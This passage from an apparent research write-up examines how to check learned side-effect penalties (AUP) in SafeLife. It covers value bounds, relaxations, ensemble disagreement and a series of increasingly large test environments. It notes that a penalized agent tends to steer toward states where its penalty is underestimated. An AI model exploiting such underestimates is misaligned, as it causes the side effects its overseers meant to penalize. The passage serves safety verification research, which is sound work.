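Foresight does not make the problem easier in a deterministic world, such as a SafeLife level in which no cells appear at random. Other relaxations change the rules, but some remove the loss that the penalty should detect. For example, if the relaxed robot can walk through crates and pull them out of corners, it loses nothing by wedging a crate in a corner. A better relaxation would let the robot jump to any cell but keep the ordinary rules for pushing crates.

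*Boosting Soft Q-Learning by Bounding* (Adamczyk, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2024) derives upper and lower bounds from any value estimate, for a form of Q-learning that also rewards randomness in the agent's actions. For ordinary Q-learning, the bounds used to check value iteration can be applied in the same way, but they require the smallest and largest errors over all states, which no one can compute in SafeLife.

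The upper and lower bounds can be close together. *On the Optimality of Implicit Feedback in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) examines control over an unreliable communication link. Performance with an ideal link gives the upper bound, and performance with a workable scheme gives the lower. Over 60 random control problems, the gap was never more than 3%, and in 75% of cases it was zero. But a 3% gap may still be too wide for calculating a penalty. For a value near 33, the gap would be about 1, and a step that the agent can undo in one move changes the value by at most that much.

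### Bounding the penalty itself

To bound a penalty, an experimenter needs bounds on the values of both the action and the no-op. Let the action's value lie between L_a and U_a and the no-op's between L_∅ and U_∅. For one auxiliary function, the exact penalty is then

- at least max(0, L_∅ − U_a, L_a − U_∅), and
- at most max(U_∅ − L_a, U_a − L_∅).

Suppose the action is worth between 1 and 3 and the no-op between 6 and 8. The exact penalty is then between 3 and 7, so a learned penalty of 2 is certainly too low. If the upper bound on the action were 7 instead of 3, the exact penalty could be between 0 and 7, so the check could not rule out a learned penalty of 2.

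Subtracting the two lower bounds, 1 for the action and 6 for the no-op, does not give a reliable estimate of the penalty. The difference is 5, but both values could be 9, for a penalty of 0, or the no-op could be worth 20 and the action 1, for a penalty of 19.

Proving that a penalty understates a loss of power takes an upper bound on the action's value and a lower bound on the no-op's. For a gain in power, it takes a lower bound on the action's value, which rollouts can provide, and an upper bound on the no-op's, which requires a relaxation. With several auxiliary functions, the bounds on the separate penalties add up, and so do the gaps between the upper and lower bounds. The SafeLife version of AUP is easier to check in this respect because it has one auxiliary function and doesn't divide by SCALE.

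A proposition in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* gives another upper bound on the exact penalty. If the agent can reliably travel between the state after the action and the state after the no-op in at most k steps each way, the two states' values differ by at most (1 − γ^k)/(1 − γ) for rewards between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.97 and k = 10, this bound is 8.8, so a learned penalty of 12 for such an action must be too high. The test can't find underestimates, and failing to find a route back doesn't prove that none exists.

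### Disagreement between estimators

A less demanding check is to train several Q-networks from different random starting points and see where they disagree. For AUP, the experimenter should compare the networks' penalties rather than their Q-values, because an error that a network makes equally for the action and the no-op cancels out in the penalty.

Disagreement among the networks is a reason to distrust an estimate, but agreement is weak evidence that it is right. If every network generalizes from open floor to a pit in the same way, they will all overvalue the pit. In SafeLife, all the networks would also learn the value of an imperfect policy, so they could all underestimate the attainable utility.

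The spread between estimators is a less reliable sign of error when their networks share parts. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) examines a model of a robot's movements with five outputs meant to act as separate estimators. They are small additions to one common network, and 89% of each estimator's parameters are identical to the others'. The spread between their estimates can't reveal errors in the common part.

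The size of the disagreement can also depend on arbitrary training settings. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) analyzes networks that fit a fixed dataset perfectly. Away from the data, their disagreement comes from their random starting weights. Doubling the scale of these weights quadruples the variance between the networks, even though the data are the same.

Disagreement between networks is least reliable as a sign of error on actions unlike the training data, where a penalty most needs checking. Vakalis (2026), in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, tested five networks that predict the effects of a simulated robot's actions. Disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.68 with the actual error when the actions came from a trained policy, but only 0.03 when they were random and so less like the training data. The figures may be different for Q-networks, which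 predict long-term values instead of what happens next.

Some methods improve on ordinary ensembles for estimating the uncertainty of learned values. *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues, 2026) reports that ordinary ensembles can become overconfident in the gaps between data points. Its method adds fixed random functions to the networks, chosen so that disagreement grows with distance from the data, and trains the uncertainty separately from the reward. On a pole-balancing task, separate training made the uncertainty track the actual value error more closely. *Universal Value-Function Uncertainties* (Zanger, Weltevrede and colleagues, 2025) replaces the ensemble with a single network whose prediction errors equal the variance of an ensemble in the limit of infinite width. This saves computation, but in that limit the method must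 also miss any errors that all the ensemble's members share.

A designer might also add the networks' disagreement to the penalty, to keep the agent away from states where the estimates are doubtful. The agent would then favor states where the estimates are too low and all the networks agree, by the same selection argument as before.

### What carries over from small environments

The algebra of penalty errors doesn't depend on the number of states, so it applies in SafeLife as well as in a three-cell corridor. The selection effect also occurs in SafeLife, where further experience can't correct the frozen Q-network's errors. However, the proof that the learned-penalty agent's on-path gap is never higher than the exact-penalty agent's assumes a perfect planner, whereas a PPO agent may never find the most attractive underestimates.

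The size of the errors may be very different. SafeLife's networks can generalize wrongly in ways that a table can't. But small errors at each step can add up to at most 33 times their size at a discount factor of γ = 0.97, compared with 250 times at 0.996. The lower discount factor also gives damage that appears 100 steps later only 5% of its full weight, so the exact penalty for an action that slowly wrecks a distant pattern could be tiny. Measuring the penalty gap would not reveal this.

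Exploration is also harder to measure. In a small gridworld, an experimenter can count how often the training data include each state. Wainwright and Eckersley note that in SafeLife levels with random events, nearly every state an agent visits is unique. Almost every count would therefore be 1. The experimenter would need a measure of similarity between states, and choosing one requires guessing how the network generalizes.

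A gap between learned and exact values could be more or less likely to do harm in SafeLife than in the gridworld tests. Each gridworld test has one side effect to avoid, while a SafeLife level has many. An underestimate therefore has more chances to change the agent's route in SafeLife, but each mistake may matter less.

### A ladder of environments

One way to study these differences is to build a series of increasingly large environments, continuing until a solver can no longer compute the exact values. In each environment the solver can handle, the experimenter measures the true penalty gap and also runs the partial checks as if the exact values were unknown.

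The BRIDGE dataset from Laidlaw and colleagues already provides many of the environments needed for a series of increasing size. It has complete tables of states and transitions for 155 environments, made up of 67 Atari games, 55 levels from the Procgen benchmark and 33 gridworlds, which range from tens of states to tens of millions. An experimenter could add auxiliary rewards to these tables and solve for the exact values. However, episodes last at most 200 steps, and all the environments are deterministic, so a separate series would have to cover randomness.

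A series of increasingly large SafeLife boards would have a large gap between those that can be solved exactly and the benchmark's 26 × 26 boards. Counting only living and dead cells and the agent's position, a 4 × 4 board has about 520,000 states, a 5 × 5 board about 420 million and a 6 × 6 board more than a trillion, so exact solution becomes infeasible at around 5 × 5. The smallest boards also behave differently, because the agent prevents births and deaths in the eight cells around it, which make up half of a 4 × 4 board. Larger boards made up mostly of walls might be more realistic steps in the series.

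On each solvable rung, the experimenter would record

- how often the bounds contain the exact penalty, and how wide they are compared with it,
- what share of the harmful underestimates each check detects, and
- how both results change as the environments grow.

The second measurement has to use the penalized agent's own path, because one missed underestimate on that path is enough to cause harm. A check that catches 95% of 1,000 harmful underestimates still misses 50.

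Before solving each new rung, the experimenter should choose the checks and predict how well they will work, because a check that works on small crate puzzles could fail on larger ones. Vakalis reports a similar failure across types of model. Combining disagreement with a measure of distance from the training data ranked errors slightly better than disagreement alone in the type of model used to develop the score, but slightly worse in two others.

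In environments too large to solve exactly, only bounds on the exact values can prove anything about a particular action. A study of such an environment could report the share of state-action pairs on the agent's path where the bounds prove the learned penalty is too low, the share where they prove it isn't, and the share where they are too wide to tell. In SafeLife, with current relaxations, the third share would probably be by far the largest.
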